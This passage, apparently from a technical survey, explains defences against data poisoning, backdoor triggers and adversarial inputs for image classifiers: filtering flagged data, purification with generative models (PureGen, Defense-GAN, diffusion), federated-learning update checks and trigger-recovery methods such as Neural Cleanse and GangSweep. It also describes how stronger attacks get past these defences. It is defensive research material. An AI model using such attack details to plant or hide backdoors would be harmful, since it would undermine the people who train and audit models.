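An overall false positive rate of 2.5% can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose the 49,750 clean images include 1,000 of an unusual kind, such as street signs covered in snow. If the detector flags 400 of these and 844 of the rest, the overall rate is still 2.5%, but the rate for snowy signs is 40%. A model trained on the remaining images may then do badly in winter, and a test set with few snowy signs would barely show the drop in accuracy.

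*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with EPIc, a defence that removes training examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. The smallest group was water birds on land in a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds, and blond men in a dataset of celebrity faces to be classified as blond or not. Most tests poisoned 1% of the training set. EPIc eventually removed almost all of the poison, but it removed examples from the smallest group at a similar rate and from the large groups far less often.

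To measure the effect of removing images from the small groups, the researchers compared ordinary EPIc with a version that could not remove them. Both versions stopped the backdoor on the faces. Accuracy on the worst-served group was 54.8% with the protected version and 40.5% with the ordinary one, while overall accuracy was about 94% with both. On the birds, the loss was 3 to 7 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs, so the evidence from the faces is stronger.

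Giving more weight to rare examples is unsafe because it can also give more weight to poison. Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on small groups, trains one model and then gives extra weight to the examples that model got wrong. On the faces, these examples included nearly all of the poison, and the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time. When the researchers kept the poison from receiving extra weight, the backdoor worked 0.3% of the time.

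A defender can set a separate cut-off for each class or known group. The quantile rule then needs at least 39 trusted images in every group to hold the false positive rate to 2.5%. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes removing flagged points from one subgroup of one class at a time, retraining, and testing the model on clean validation data. This helps the defender find the subgroup with the most poison before discarding much data from the others. Both methods require group labels, which many datasets lack.

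### What to do with flagged points

The simplest treatment is to delete the flagged points. In the worked example, this removes 1,244 clean images, 2.5% of the total. That loss is small if the images are ordinary but serious if they include most of a rare group.

The defender could send all 1,482 flagged images to a person, who would need about four hours at ten seconds each. Whether this helps depends on the attack. The professional labellers in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues caught most flipped labels but little of the poison that changed only the image, and they wrongly marked 9.13% of clean images as poisoned. The table applies their error rates to the flagged images.

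| Treatment | Poisoned images still in the data | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every flagged image | 12 | 1,244 |
| Delete what a person confirms, if the attack flipped labels | 32 | 114 |
| Delete what a person confirms, if the attack changed only images | 217 | 114 |

In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images appear to be correctly labeled, so a reviewer who judges them by appearance would return most of them to the training set. Reviewers should therefore be allowed to restore a flagged image only when there is other evidence in its favor, such as a reliable source. They are more useful for noticing that many of the flagged images come from one contributor, or that most of them belong to a legitimate but unusual group.

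Correcting the label keeps the image in use. This suits flipped labels, and it can also counter a dirty-label backdoor, since a stamped 7 labeled 7 trains the model to ignore the stamp. It doesn't help against clean-label poison, where the labels are already correct. *DataElixir* (Zhou, 2024) changes both labels and images. It repeatedly adds noise to each image and removes the noise with a generative model, and it treats the image as suspicious if the predicted label changes along the way. It then replaces the suspicious image with a purified version and takes the new label from a model trained to be free of the backdoor.

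The defender can also keep flagged points but reduce their weight in the training loss. With a weight of 0.1, the 238 flagged poisoned images in the example count as about 24 images, and the 1,244 flagged clean ones as about 124. This limits the damage from wrong flags, but the flagged poison and the 12 missed poisoned images together still have the weight of about 36 images.

A more drastic choice is to keep only the points most likely to be clean. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, select images about which a model remains uncertain during training, because models tend to become confident about backdoor images very quickly. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

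$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x).$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.06, and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.67. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model briefly, and use the average entropy of the images it classifies correctly as the cut-off.
2. Continue training. In each pass, make the model less certain about images that already have high entropy, which widens the gap between them and the poison.
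3. Rescale the entropies to run from 0 to 1 in each pass, and average them over all passes.
4. Keep the images with the highest averages, and train a new model on them from scratch.

Averaging matters because selecting points by their entropies from a single pass often lets in a lot of poison, especially late in training. Zhao and Wressnegger report that the full method, which needs no trusted set, stopped every backdoor they tested with little loss of accuracy and took about as long as ordinary training. However, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that when an attacker adds only a few poisoned points, these can be as hard to learn as rare clean ones, so a method that favours uncertain examples might select them.

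### PureGen: purifying the whole training set

Purification can be used without deciding whether each point is poisoned. *PureGen* (Bhat, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) passes every training image through a generative model before training the classifier. It uses two kinds of generative model, neither of which is a GAN.

The first is an energy-based model, a network that gives each image $x$ a number $G(x)$, called its energy. Natural images have low energy, and poisoned images tend to have higher energy. PureGen changes the image in small steps:

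$$x_{\text{new}} = x - s\,\nabla G(x) + \sqrt{2s}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $s$ is the step size, $\nabla G(x)$ is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The second term moves the image towards lower energy, and the noise helps break up the attacker's pattern. For a single pixel with value 0.9 and energy $(x-0.5)^2$, a step of size 0.1 would move the value to 0.82 before adding noise. The second kind of model, a diffusion model, adds noise to the image over several steps and then removes it with a trained network.

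Too few purification steps leave the poison in place, and too many erase detail that the classifier needs. After about 150 steps of the energy-based model or 75 of the diffusion model, a purified image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version.

Bhat and colleagues tested PureGen on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned. Gradient matching is a clean-label attack on one chosen image, and its success rate is the share of 100 trials in which it worked. The figures for Narcissus are averages over the ten classes. The last row comes from *PUREVQ-GAN*, a later paper that uses the same tests.

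| Defence | Gradient matching: attack success | Gradient matching: clean accuracy | Narcissus: attack success | Narcissus: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 94.8% | 44.0% | 94.9% |
| EPIc | 10% | 85.1% | 27.3% | 82.2% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 90.0% | 1.8% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 93.0% | 1.4% | 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 91.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0% | 92.8% | 1.6% | 94.6% |

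Saving each image as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, did almost as well as PureGen here and took very little computation. PureGen's advantage was clearer on CINIC-10, a larger dataset, where Narcissus succeeded 18.9% of the time after JPEG compression and 4.8% to 7.7% of the time after PureGen. A defender should try compression first and compare any defense that needs more computation against it.

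On a TPU, a specialised AI chip, purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model. Training one classifier took about 3,690 seconds, so purification added 25% or 113% to that time, plus the time needed to train the generative model. The defender does this work once and can reuse the purified images. The generative model does not need a trusted set. When Bhat and colleagues trained it on fully poisoned images, the Narcissus attack succeeded less than 2% of the time at its usual strength.

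PureVQ-GAN is more than 50 times faster than such methods because it processes each image only once. It divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, matches each cell to the closest of 512 stored patterns, and rebuilds the image from those patterns. A faint alteration is unlikely to survive because the stored patterns cannot represent it. Without the discriminator, the defence still worked, but the images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate.

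Stronger attacks can still succeed after purification. When Narcissus altered pixels by up to 16 steps on the 255-step scale and poisoned an entire class, or 10% of the dataset, it succeeded 54% of the time against the best version of PureGen. Purification also does not correct wrong labels.

Scores and purification can be combined. One version of PureGen purifies only the images with the highest energy. Against the 16-step attack at a poisoning rate of 1%, this version had a clean accuracy of 90.5%, and the attack succeeded about 6% of the time. Purifying every image gave a clean accuracy of about 86%. But the selective version still requires a cut-off, and the researchers needed extensive trials to find the right share of images to purify.

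### Checking the retrained model

After treating the data, the defender should train a new model from scratch, because the old one has already learned from the poison. A high detection rate does not guarantee that the new model is safe. In one test by Li and colleagues, TraceGuard found 91% of the poison, yet the attack success rate after retraining was 94%, slightly higher than before. When they removed only the poison that TraceGuard found, and no clean data, the rate was 79%. When they removed all the poison, it was 1.6%.

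The defender should measure clean accuracy for each class or known group as well as overall. Besides the unfiltered model recommended earlier, it helps to train a model after removing as many points at random as the filter removed. If this model loses as much accuracy as the filtered one, the loss comes from having less data. If the filtered model loses more, the filter has probably removed something important. The same comparison can show whether an attack failed because of the filter's choices or just because there was less data. Against one backdoor, random removal left the attack's success rate above 87%, while TraceGuard reduced it to about 4%.

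To measure how often the attack still succeeds, the defender needs the trigger, but may not know it. If the flagged images share a visible mark, the defender can add that mark to trusted images from other classes and count how many the new model assigns to the suspected target class. If the attack succeeds on none of 300 images, its true success rate is probably below 1%. If the backdoor still works, the defender can loosen the cut-off for the affected class or discard everything from the sources that supplied the confirmed poison, then retrain and test again.

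## Using a GAN to test a model when its training data cannot be seen

Some defenders never see the training data. A hospital that trains a shared model with other hospitals may not be allowed to look at their patients' records, and a company that downloads a finished model usually receives only its parameters. Both can still test the model using a generator, which can supply artificial examples for the hospital and possible triggers for the company.

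### How a poisoned update enters a shared model

In each round of federated learning, a central server sends the current shared model to some of the participants. They train it on their own data, which they keep, and send back the new parameters, known as an update. The server usually combines the updates by federated averaging, which van Moergestel (2025), in *Improving Defenses against Backdoors in Federated Learning using Data Generation*, writes as

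$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_{k,t+1}.$$

Here $\theta_{k,t+1}$ stands for the parameters that participant $k$ sends back, $n_k$ is the number of examples that participant has, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ participants. If a participant with 100 examples returns 1.0 for a parameter and one with 300 examples returns 2.0, the new value is 1.75.

An attacker who takes part can train on poisoned data or alter the parameters directly. Suppose ten participants have equal amounts of data, and honest training would raise one parameter by 1. If one attacker lowers it by 5 instead, the average change falls to 0.4. With two such attackers, the average change is −0.2, so the parameter in the shared model decreases instead of increasing.

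The server can limit this damage without a GAN. If it scales down any change larger than 1, the two attackers can each contribute only −1, and the average change is 0.6. If it takes the median instead of the average, the change stays at 1 as long as most participants are honest. But scaling down can discard useful information from large honest updates, as van Moergestel notes, and neither method reliably stops a backdoored update that resembles an ordinary one. Attackers may also use GANs to make poisoned local data look legitimate. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that existing defences generally miss such data, and proposes comparing the participants' models across several kinds of features.

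### PDGAN: testing participants on rebuilt examples

PDGAN (2019) was an early attempt to test each participant's update with generated data. The survey *Federated Learning* (2024) describes how the server uses a GAN to rebuild examples from the parameters in the updates. The server then measures the accuracy of each participant's model on these examples and drops any participant whose accuracy is below a set level.

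PDGAN can catch an attacker whose model has become inaccurate, but a backdoored model can still pass its test. PDGAN also creates a privacy problem, because the better the server rebuilds participants' examples, the more it may learn about data they meant to keep private.

### Training the generator from the shared model

Zafar, Teixeira and Toor (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, train the generator without any real examples. They criticise the only earlier GAN-based method they knew of for needing a separate dataset. In their framework, each round runs as follows:

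1. The server sends the current shared model to a random group of participants.
2. While they train, the server trains a conditional generator, using the shared model as the discriminator.
3. The server generates the same number of examples for every class.
4. It tests each returned update on these examples and rejects those that score too low.
5. It combines the remaining updates.

The generator's objective is

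$$\min_G\; \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\ell(D(G(z \mid y)),\, y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the shared model and $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. If the shared model gives a generated 7 a probability of 0.5 of being a 7, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.99, it is 0.01.

This method differs from a standard GAN because the shared model never compares generated examples with real ones, and its parameters stay fixed while the generator trains. The objective doesn't reward realism or variety, so the generator could satisfy it with one strange image per class, such as an unrealistic image that the model classifies as a 7. Zafar and colleagues accept that the generated examples may not look like the participants' data, since the examples only have to reflect how the shared model separates the classes. The shared model therefore has to be reasonably accurate and free of poison at the start.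 They suggest training it first with a few trusted participants, using a pre-trained model, or combining updates in a more robust way in the early rounds.

They tested the framework on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with 100 participants, ten chosen at random in each round. Training lasted 100 rounds, or 200 for CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 30% of the participants were attackers, who sent random noise, flipped the signs of their updates, trained on wrong labels or planted a backdoor. The table gives the results with 30% attackers and moderately uneven data, when the server rejected updates that scored below a fixed threshold. The accuracy columns cover the three attacks other than the backdoor.

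| Dataset | Accuracy: plain averaging | Accuracy: fixed threshold | Backdoor success: plain averaging | Backdoor success: fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10–15% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10–12% | 88% | 89% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10–47% | 86% | 98% | 96% |

In these tests, the fixed threshold caught nearly every update from the three attacks on accuracy and rejected at most 4% of honest updates. It caught only about 1% of backdoored updates. The generated examples contain no trigger, so a backdoored model classifies them about as well as an honest one.

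A fixed threshold also has to suit the model and the dataset, so Zafar and colleagues tried thresholds that adapt to each round, such as the median score. The median threshold rejects about half of all updates even when there are no attackers. On MNIST with 10% attackers, it rejected 43% of the honest updates.

The median rule fails in any round where attackers outnumber honest participants. If each round draws ten participants at random from 100, and 30 of the 100 are attackers, this happens in about 4% of rounds. When 30% of participants flipped the signs of their updates on MNIST, the adaptive rules gave final accuracies between 10% and 53%, although the paper's text reports 99%.

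The median rule stopped the backdoor completely on MNIST with 10% or 20% attackers. On CIFAR-10, it could make the backdoor more effective. With 10% attackers and uneven data, it rejected 30% of the backdoored updates but 47% of the honest ones, which raised the attackers' share of the accepted updates from about 10% to 13%. The backdoor then worked 47% of the time, compared with 30% under plain averaging.

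Starting with a better shared model made the backdoor less successful. Zafar and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model without attackers before letting 10% attackers join. With the median rule, the backdoor's success rate was about 20% after 100 clean rounds, compared with 60% after five or ten. Few real systems could guarantee 100 rounds without an attacker.

Simpler defences were often enough when there were few attackers. With 10% attackers, taking the median of every parameter kept accuracy within 2 percentage points of that achieved with the fixed threshold on all three datasets. The median also did better against the backdoor on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though not on CIFAR-10. The generator's clearest advantage was against crude attacks by 20% or 30% of participants. The server must also see each update to test it, so this method can't be used in systems that encrypt updates so that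 the server can read only their sum.

### Honest participants with unusual data

An honest participant's update can look like an attack. Suppose one participant has only 1s and 7s, while the others have all ten digits. Training on those two digits biases the shared model towards them and may make it worse at recognizing the rest. The update then lies far from the others, and the updated model's accuracy on a balanced set of generated digits may be low. A server that rejects the update loses the information in that participant's data. In a group of hospitals, it might reject the update from the only hospital that treats a rare disease.

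Many defences group similar updates and treat the outliers as suspicious. Van Moergestel explains that these defences work poorly when participants have different kinds of data, because the natural differences hide the ones that attackers cause. A server that widens its limits to keep unusual participants will also admit more attackers.

Van Moergestel proposes making the participants' datasets more alike by adding GAN-generated examples. In the example above, the participant with only 1s and 7s would receive generated examples of the other eight digits. Its update should be closer to those of other honest participants, making an attacker's update easier to pick out. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding generated examples improved existing defences against backdoors, even though the images were of low quality and limited variety.

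The method needs a generator that can produce examples of the classes a participant is missing. A participant with no 4s cannot train a generator to make them from its own data, so the generator has to learn from other participants or from an outside dataset. Attackers can also ignore the generated examples. This does not defeat the method, which is meant to make honest updates more alike, but a careful attacker can still try to imitate those updates.

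### Neural Cleanse: the smallest pattern for each class

A defender who downloads a finished model has no updates to compare. The usual starting point is Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches the model itself for a trigger. For example, making a model classify images of every digit as 0 normally requires changing many pixels. If the model has a backdoor that makes it output 0, changing a few pixels in one corner may be enough.

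For each class $t$, the defender uses clean images $x$ to find a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that solve

$$\min_{m,p}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1.$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much the pattern replaces the original image there. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term pushes the altered images into class $t$, and the second keeps the mask small.

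The defender then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose the masks for the ten digits have sizes 12, 57, 58, 60, 62, 63, 64, 66, 69 and 71. The median is 62.5 and the median absolute deviation is 4. The smallest mask is 50.5 below the median, and dividing this by $1.4826 \times 4$ gives a score of about 8.5. A class with a score above 2 counts as an outlier, so the defender would suspect a backdoor for the class with the smallest mask. The defender removes the backdoor by training the model further on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered pattern.

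Neural Cleanse does not always work, even on simple models. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) used it on backdoored MNIST models and found anomalies in only about 18% of them.

### Recovering many triggers instead of one

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, identified one reason why repair can fail. They planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with a single 3-by-3-pixel trigger, then searched for the trigger from different random starting points. They found a continuous range of patterns that activated the backdoor, many of them more effectively than the original. When the trigger was a checkerboard, the reversed checkerboard also worked. Training the model to ignore one of these patterns may leave it vulnerable to the others, including the attacker's.

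Their method trains a generator to produce the whole range. An ordinary GAN cannot do this, because it needs real examples to imitate and the defender has no examples of working triggers. Qiao and colleagues use the suspect model to test each generated trigger instead. In simplified form, the generator's loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{H}(G).$$

$F$ is the average probability that the suspect model gives the target class when the trigger is pasted onto clean images. With $\beta$ at 0.8, a trigger with $F = 0.6$ receives a penalty of 0.2, and one with $F = 0.9$ receives none. $\hat{H}$ is a second network's estimate of the entropy of the generated triggers, which is higher when they are more varied. The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. When $\alpha$ was 0, the generator kept producing a few similar triggers, much as in mode collapse. When $\alpha$ was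 10, many of the triggers did not work.

The defence has three steps:

1. Train a generator for every class, and suspect any class for which the generated triggers usually work.
2. For each suspect class, train several generators with different values of $\beta$.
3. Paste generated triggers onto about 1% of the clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model further.

There are 512 possible black-and-white patterns of 3 by 3 pixels, but only 51 if rotations, reflections and colour reversals count as the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues tested all 51 as triggers on CIFAR-10. The generated triggers worked at least 94.3% of the time for the attacked class and less than 5.8% for the others, which made the attacked class easy to identify. Repair with the best setting reduced the original triggers' success rates from 92.3%–99.8% to 1.2%–5.9%, with no loss of clean accuracy. Repair with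 a single recovered pattern left success rates of 2.4% to 51.4%.

These results depended on considerable knowledge of the attack. The defender knew the trigger's size and used 8,000 clean images for the search and repair. All the triggers were small squares, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work against large or irregular ones.

### DeepInspect: a search without clean images

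*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for defenders who have no clean images. It first uses model inversion to find inputs that the suspect model confidently assigns to each class, and these replace the missing data. A conditional generator then produces triggers for any chosen class, with the suspect model as a fixed discriminator.

The generator's loss has three parts. One grows when the altered input does not end up in the chosen class, and another is meant to keep that input from looking artificial. The third limits the size of the trigger:

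$$\max\big(0,\; \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - \tau\big).$$

If the limit $\tau$ is 20, a trigger whose pixel changes add up to 26 incurs a penalty of 6. As in Neural Cleanse, the defender then looks for a class with an unusually small trigger. A single generator produces triggers for all classes, whereas Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each.

Chen, Fu and colleagues tested models that classify digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and faces, including a face model with 2,622 classes. DeepInspect flagged every backdoored model and no clean ones. This is weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because they tested only a few models. If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean classes would fall below the cut-off of 2. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a clean model with 1,000 classes would have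 about 23 false alarms. A defender should set the cut-off by running the method on similar models known to be clean.

The DeepInspect paper also says that its method needs only the model's confidence scores, so it could test a model behind an online service. But training the generator requires gradients, which online services do not normally provide, so the defender would have to estimate them from a very large number of queries.

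### GangSweep: several triggers at once

An attacker may plant more than one trigger. Neural Cleanse tends to stop at the first pattern that works, because its loss is then close to zero and can barely fall further. In *GangSweep*, Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020) tested a model with triggers in the two bottom corners of the image. Neural Cleanse recovered only the one on the right, while GangSweep recovered both.

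GangSweep trains a generator for each class using a small set of clean images. The generator receives an image $x$ and produces a change $G(x)$ for that image. Its loss adds the size of the change to a multiple of

$$\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} f_i(x+G(x)) - f_t(x+G(x)),\; 0\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is the probability that the suspect model gives class $i$. If the chosen class $t$ has a probability of 0.2 and the most likely other class has 0.7, this term is 0.5. It falls to zero once class $t$ is the most likely.

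The defender then compares the changes made to different images. For a clean class, turning a 2 into a 0 takes different changes from turning a 6 into a 0. If the class has been attacked, the same trigger works on both images, so the generator produces nearly the same change each time. GangSweep therefore looks for changes that shift the features of all images by a large and similar amount. Zhu and colleagues report that it detected and removed backdoors from three kinds of attack on five datasets, including attacks with several or partly transparent triggers.

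| Method | What the defender needs | Sign of an attacked class |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Clean images and the parameters | One unusually small pattern |
| Qiao and colleagues | Clean images, the parameters and the trigger's approximate size | Generated triggers that usually work |
| DeepInspect | Confidence scores, and in practice gradients | Unusually small generated triggers |
| GangSweep | A few clean images and the parameters | Similar changes to different images |

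### How these methods hold up now

All four methods search for a pattern that works on many images. A dynamic backdoor, with a different trigger for each image, may have no such pattern. The methods are also designed for image classifiers, and gradient searches failed to find the true trigger in the language models discussed earlier.

Later researchers kept the idea of recovering triggers and then training the model to ignore them. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (2022) reports that its version, BaEraser, lowered the success rates of three kinds of attack by an average of 99% on four datasets, without full access to the training data. A trigger search is still a reasonable test for a defender who has an image classifier and some clean images. If the search finds a suspicious pattern, the defender can check whether the pattern also works on new images. Finding nothing does not show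 that the model is clean.

### Image quality, privacy and cost

Generators do best on small, simple images. Chen, Fu and colleagues called training one for large images "prohibitively costly and unstable", so they had to train another network to compress the images first, which let the generator work with fewer numbers. Poor images are a bigger problem when participants train on them than when they are only used to probe how a model separates its classes, as in the framework of Zafar and colleagues. A shared model trained on poor images may learn the generator's mistakes.

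Better images increase the privacy risk described for PDGAN. Model inversion carries a similar risk because it can recover information about a downloaded model's training data. A defender should treat generated examples as confidential if the original data were, since examples made by a network are not necessarily anonymous.

The amount of computation depends on how many generators the defender has to train. GangSweep needs one per class, which means ten for CIFAR-10 and 2,622 for the face models used to test DeepInspect. DeepInspect trains only one, but its developers acknowledge in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) that its running time rises significantly for large models. In federated learning, the server trains the generator in every round, or 200 times in the CIFAR-10 experiments. It can do this while the participants are training, so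 a round is delayed only if training the generator takes longer than the participants' training. Zafar and colleagues give no running times, but they warn that the extra computation may limit their method in large systems.

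## Cleaning inputs with a generative model before prediction

Adversarial examples reach a model after training, so a defender has to deal with them while the model is in use. One approach is to purify every input by using a generative model to replace the received image with a similar one that looks like clean data. The classifier receives only the replacement. PureGen, described earlier, purifies a whole training set once. At prediction time, the defender has to purify each new input, and an attacker can keep trying new ones. Purification doesn't change the classifier, so it can protect a model that would be expensive to retrain.

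### How Defense-GAN works

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, built a purifier from a Wasserstein GAN trained on clean images. For a received image $x$, it searches for the generator input whose output lies closest to $x$:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2.$$

The search has four steps:

1. Choose $R$ random starting values of $z$.
2. From each one, take $L$ gradient steps that reduce the distance between $G(z)$ and $x$.
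3. Keep the result whose image is closest to $x$, and call it $z^*$.
4. Give the classifier $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$.

AnoGAN, the anomaly detector described earlier, runs a similar search but uses the remaining distance as an anomaly score. Defense-GAN can also flag inputs this way, though Samangouei and colleagues found that very small alterations were hard to detect without many false alarms.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the generator can only make images whose pixels are equal, so $G(z) = (z, z)$. An attacker changes the image (0.7, 0.7) to (0.9, 0.5). The squared distance between the generated image and the changed one is $(z-0.9)^2 + (z-0.5)^2$, and its slope is $4z - 2.8$. Starting from $z = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves $z$ to 0.28, then 0.45, then 0.55, and reaches 0.696 after ten steps, so the classifier receives (0.696, 0.696), which is almost exactly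 the original image.

Samangouei and colleagues expected this to happen with real images too. If GAN training reached its ideal end, the generator could reproduce every clean image, so purification would leave clean images almost unchanged. An attacker's alterations do not resemble the training data, so the generator should be unable to produce the altered images. They also expected the search to hinder attackers, who would have to work out how changing each pixel affects the result of $L$ successive steps.

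### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The main experiments used four classifiers, with $L = 200$ and $R = 10$. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the black-box tests, the attacker knew neither the classifier nor the defence and prepared the images on a substitute model. In the white-box tests, the attacker knew both. The table gives the range of accuracies under attacks that take a single gradient step.

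| Dataset | Attacker's knowledge | Accuracy with no defence | Accuracy with Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Black-box | 21–81% | 88–94% |
| MNIST | White-box | 2–33% | 94–99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Black-box | 21–51% | 37–59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White-box | 8–14% | 63–90% |

Changes of 0.3 make some of the clothing pictures hard for a person to recognise. Under a black-box attack on Fashion-MNIST, another classifier protected by Defense-GAN was 88% accurate when changes were limited to 0.1 and 51% accurate when the limit was 0.3.

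In the table, attackers with full knowledge (white-box) did worse than attackers with none (black-box). One classifier kept 88% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST against the white-box attack but only 48% to 59% against the black-box ones. A fully informed attacker could also use the black-box attacks, so the 88% cannot reflect real robustness and suggests that the white-box attack was not working properly.

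### Choosing the number of steps and starts

The next table shows how $L$ and $R$ affected one classifier on MNIST, with and without a black-box attack.

| Steps $L$ | Starts $R$ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 10 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 10 | 99.6% | 90.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 70.4% | 53.3% |
| 100 | 20 | 99.7% | 94.6% |

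If the search takes too few steps, the rebuilt digit does not resemble the original closely enough. If it takes too many, it also begins to reproduce the attacker's changes, so accuracy under attack falls even as accuracy on clean inputs rises. The number of starts matters even more than the number of steps, because a single search often gets stuck at a poor match.

Each image took about 0.68 seconds with 200 steps and ten starts on a graphics card of the time, so 10,000 images would take nearly two hours. Doubling the number of steps, $L$, roughly doubles the time, but raising the number of starts, $R$, from one to 20 increases it by only about half, because the searches run in parallel. Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that $L$ and $R$ may be hard to choose without knowing the attack, and that a poorly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and altered images.

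### What an informed attacker could do

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference, including Defense-GAN. Seven relied on depriving attackers of useful gradients, which made attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. One sign they list of this problem is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one, as in the Defense-GAN results.

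They tested Defense-GAN on MNIST because, they report, nobody had shown it to be effective on CIFAR-10. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 55%.

Athalye and colleagues also found that adversarial examples exist within the generator's range, which undermines the reasoning behind the defence. In the two-pixel example, an attacker could change (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.8). The generator can produce that image exactly, so purification would leave it unchanged, and the classifier might still misclassify it. They found such images for MNIST digits. On average, the alterations had to be only 1.46 times as large as those that fooled an unprotected classifier. A perfect search would therefore have left Defense-GAN with an accuracy of 0%. The real search is imperfect and changed these images slightly, which was enough to stop them from fooling the classifier.

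*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) later overcame this accidental protection, reducing Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the same limit on alterations and to 5% with the settings its developers had recommended. Most of the 55% accuracy measured before had come from weaknesses in the earlier attack.

### PixelDefend and score-based purification

Other researchers kept the idea of moving an input towards clean data but replaced the GAN. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it. Adversarial images tended to have much lower probabilities than clean ones. PixelDefend therefore looks for the most probable image $x^*$ near the received one:

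$$\max_{x^*} p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^* - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

Finding the best image exactly would take too long, so the method works through the pixels in order. If a pixel has the value 120 and the limit is 16, the method chooses the most probable value between 104 and 136.

On CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 on a 0-255 scale, PixelDefend raised accuracy against the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%, and the method processed 3.6 images per second. Song and colleagues also tried attacking the purifier and classifier together. After about ten hours they had 100 images, none of which fooled the system, and they took this as evidence that such attacks were difficult. Athalye and colleagues later reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend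 to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust.

Later purifiers used energy-based models, but typically needed more than 1,000 steps per image. Yoon, Hwang and Lee (2021), in *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models*, shortened the process by training a network to estimate the score $s(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable fastest. Their method first adds random noise $\varepsilon$, then takes a series of steps of size $\alpha_t$:

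$$x_0 = x + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t\, s(x_t).$$

The noise is larger than the attacker's changes and masks them. It also makes the image more like the noisy images the network was trained on. The defender repeats the process ten times with different noise and averages the classifier's predictions.

The method was 69.7% accurate against the strongest attack that Yoon and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The initial noise reduced the method's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.1% but raised its accuracy against one black-box attack from 47.6% to 80.8%. The unprotected classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.8%.

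### Why diffusion models replaced GANs

DiffPure, a method from 2022, purifies each input with a diffusion model, as one version of PureGen does for training images. It first mixes the received image with noise,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9 and the attacker has changed a pixel by 0.06, the change shrinks to 0.057, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

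Diffusion models have several advantages over GANs for this task. Defense-GAN has to rebuild the whole image from a short list of numbers, so it loses anything the generator cannot make, such as the crossed 7s in the earlier example of mode collapse. Diffusion purification starts from the received image and, at moderate noise levels, keeps its overall shape. It also needs no search from random starting points. Training is simpler too, because the network $\epsilon_\theta$ only has to predict the noise in an image by minimising a single loss,

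$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert_2^2\right],$$

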